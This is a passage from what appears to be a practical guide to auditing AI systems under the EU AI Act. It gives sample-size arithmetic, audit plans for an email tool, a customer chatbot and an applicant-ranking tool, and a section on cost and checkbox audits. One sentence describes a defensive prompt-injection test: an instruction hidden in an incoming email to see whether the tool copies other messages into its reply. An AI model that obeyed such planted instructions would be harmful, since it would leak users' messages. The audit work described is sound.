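Until an authority sets a threshold, an organisation can work backwards from the people affected. If a system decides *N* cases a year and the organisation is prepared to defend at most *H* serious errors, the failure rate must stay below H/N, which takes about

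n ≈ 3N/H

clean tests. For 20,000 applicants and 20 serious errors, that is 3,000 tests. The formula also shows when testing is pointless. If *H* is three or less, the number of tests is at least as large as the number of cases, so a person might as well check every case. A firm with 30 applicants should simply read the applications.

This calculation suits honest mistakes, but it should not be used to set an acceptable amount of discrimination per year. Discrimination needs a separate test, and it needs to be corrected whenever the test finds it.

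### Plan one: drafting internal emails

A company gives the email tool to 500 employees, who read every draft before sending it. They can notice most errors and correct many of the rest with a second email. The Act requires the provider to mark the generated text, and requires both the provider and the company to support their staff's AI literacy, while everything else in this plan is good practice rather than a legal requirement.

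The auditor examines the tool as the company has set it up. She needs the vendor's instructions, a list of the data the tool can read, and a list of any reports it can produce about staff. She then picks 60 drafting tasks at random from ordinary work and checks them for serious errors, such as a wrong price or a confidential detail sent to the wrong person. If she finds none, she can estimate that the rate of serious errors is below 5%, which is low enough as long as someone reads each draft.

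In a few extra tests, the auditor should hide an instruction in an incoming email and check whether the tool obeys it, for instance by copying other messages into its reply. Employees would not notice this danger.

A member of the company's compliance or security team who did not choose the tool can do all this in about two days. She should speak to several employees who use it, including some who write in a second language. If the tool stores data about individuals, she should also speak to staff representatives.

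### Plan two: a public customer chatbot

An energy supplier's chatbot handles 500,000 conversations a year. It explains bills and payment plans but does not assess whether customers can pay. Some customers are in debt, and at night they have no one else to ask. The Act requires that customers be told they are talking to an AI and that its output be marked as AI-generated. It leaves the accuracy of the answers to the supplier and other laws.

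The audit covers the finished chatbot, including its prompt, the documents it retrieves and the way it hands customers over to staff. The auditor reads the model developer's list of known weaknesses, the complaints log and a set of past conversations with personal data removed. If the chatbot has not launched yet, the auditor can use transcripts of telephone calls instead of past conversations.

She should agree on what counts as a serious failure before she sees any results. Here it might be an answer that could cause a customer to lose money, their energy supply or a legal right. Debt advisers, a consumer organisation and disabled customers should help write that definition, because they know which wrong answers do the most damage.

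Two reviewers then grade 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If they find no serious failure, the rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 500 serious failures a year. The auditor adds conversations until she has about 300 from customers in debt and 300 in each smaller language. Testers also try to provoke harmful answers, and she reports those results separately.

A sample this large will probably contain some failures. The supplier should then publish the failure rate internally, repair the faults and test again on a new sample, since a repaired chatbot will pass the questions that exposed the faults.

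An internal team can do most of the work if it does not report to the people who built the chatbot. An outside reviewer should choose and regrade about 300 of the conversations. After launch, the team can grade 100 random conversations a week. At that rate it needs 30 weeks to reach 3,000, and it has to start the count again whenever the model changes.

### Plan three: ranking job applicants

The warehouse employer with 20,000 applicants gets the deepest of the three audits. It uses a tool to rank applicants and rejects everyone outside the top tenth without opening their files. Applicants can't realistically avoid the tool, many need the work, and they can't see when it makes a mistake.

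This audit also has the largest legally required part, made up of the provider's conformity assessment and the employer's duties as a deployer. Both apply from 2 December 2027. A public employer must also keep its fundamental rights impact assessment up to date, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points out. The Act does not prescribe the sample sizes below or require an outside auditor.

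The scope covers the tool, the job adverts, the cut-off and the recruiters. The auditor needs the current prompt, the model version, the logs and the provider's test results, and she should repeat some of those tests herself. Four kinds of test matter most:

- For wrongful rejections, recruiters who have not seen the ranking pick out 300 clearly qualified people from a random sample of past applications, and the auditor counts how many of them the tool rejects. The 3/n rule is no help here, because some failures are certain. If the tool rejects 10% of these applicants, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, and 1,000 applications would reduce it to 1.9.
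- For discrimination, she submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a name, an age or a mention of disability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, she needs roughly 7.85 × *c*/*g*² pairs, where *c* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes and *g* is the gap. If 7% of decisions change, a gap of three percentage points takes about 610 pairs, and a gap of one point takes about 5,500.
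- For arbitrariness, she compares several versions of the tool that perform equally well overall and counts the applicants on whom they disagree.
- For oversight, she places 60 wrongly ranked files among the real ones and counts how many the recruiters correct.

The third test adapts a proposal from *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026). They point out that equally accurate models can reject different people, so an applicant may miss out on a job because of a developer's arbitrary choice of model. They read the Act as requiring providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, and want deployers to know whose results are unreliable. Their method involves retraining the model, which a firm with a licensed model usually can't do. The firm can instead compare results across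 prompts or model versions, and send applicants whose results differ to a recruiter.

An outside auditor should choose the CVs and keep them secret from the provider. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. The auditor should also interview rejected applicants, a disability organisation and worker representatives. They may know about problems that can't be seen in a CV, such as an online form that times out for people who type slowly.

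### Events that reopen the classification

A change can affect a product's tier, whether its old test results still hold, or both. For example, new marketing can change the tier even if the software stays the same, and a model update can make every test result obsolete without affecting the tier.

| Event | Email tool | Customer chatbot | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Managers use its data to assess staff: high-risk | It starts to estimate whether customers can repay a loan: high-risk | The employer uses it for promotions: still high-risk, with a new assessment |
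| New marketing | The vendor advertises it for spotting weak performers: high-risk | The vendor sells it for any task, without limits: high-risk under the Commission's draft | The vendor also offers it to banks for loans: another high-risk use to assess |
| Model update | Same tier; repeat the 60 tests | Same tier; start the count of clean tests again | Same tier; repeat the tests and check whether the law requires a new assessment |
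| New user group | Same tier; test the new language or department | Same tier; ask the five questions again, especially if children start using it | Usually the same tier; repeat the discrimination tests with suitable names and CVs |

For high-risk systems, some of these events can also require a new conformity assessment. A change in software architecture may be enough, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. Under *Article 43*, the rule applies even if the same deployer keeps using the system, so it also covers an employer that keeps a heavily altered tool for its own use.

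Nobody has to repeat the 60 email tests or regrade the chatbot's conversations after an update. The simplest good practice is to list the events in the audit report as expiry conditions and assign one named person to watch for them. That person should receive the vendor's release notes and new advertisements, because either can change the result.

### What it costs, and how an audit can become paperwork

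Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their first level could cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at the second $1 million or more, and one at the higher levels several million dollars a year. They call these figures loose and very uncertain, and the figures are for audits of frontier developers, not ordinary products. No small firm could pay that much to audit a ranking tool. But if 1,000 products rely on the same $600,000 audit, it costs $600 per product, which is the main economic argument for reusing the governance and model layers.

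At the application layer, an audit mainly requires people's time. If a reviewer needs four minutes per conversation, 3,000 conversations take 200 hours, or 400 if a second reviewer also reads them. The discrimination test requires much less time from people because software can compare the two decisions in each pair without a human grader. A provider could run all 5,500 pairs overnight, so the effort involved is a poor reason to leave this test out.

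A company can also save money by auditing only documents, and the internal procedure for most Annex III systems makes this easy. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and accept that their own first audit level would miss gaps between what a company writes and what it does. For example, a recruitment firm could have a flawless policy on human oversight while its recruiters never open a rejected file. An auditor who planted sixty files would discover this within a week.

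Test results can be as uninformative as written policies. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If its provider may repeat the audit with fresh questions, the system has a more than 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even if the provider never improves it. An auditor should therefore register each round of tests before it starts and report every round, including the failures.
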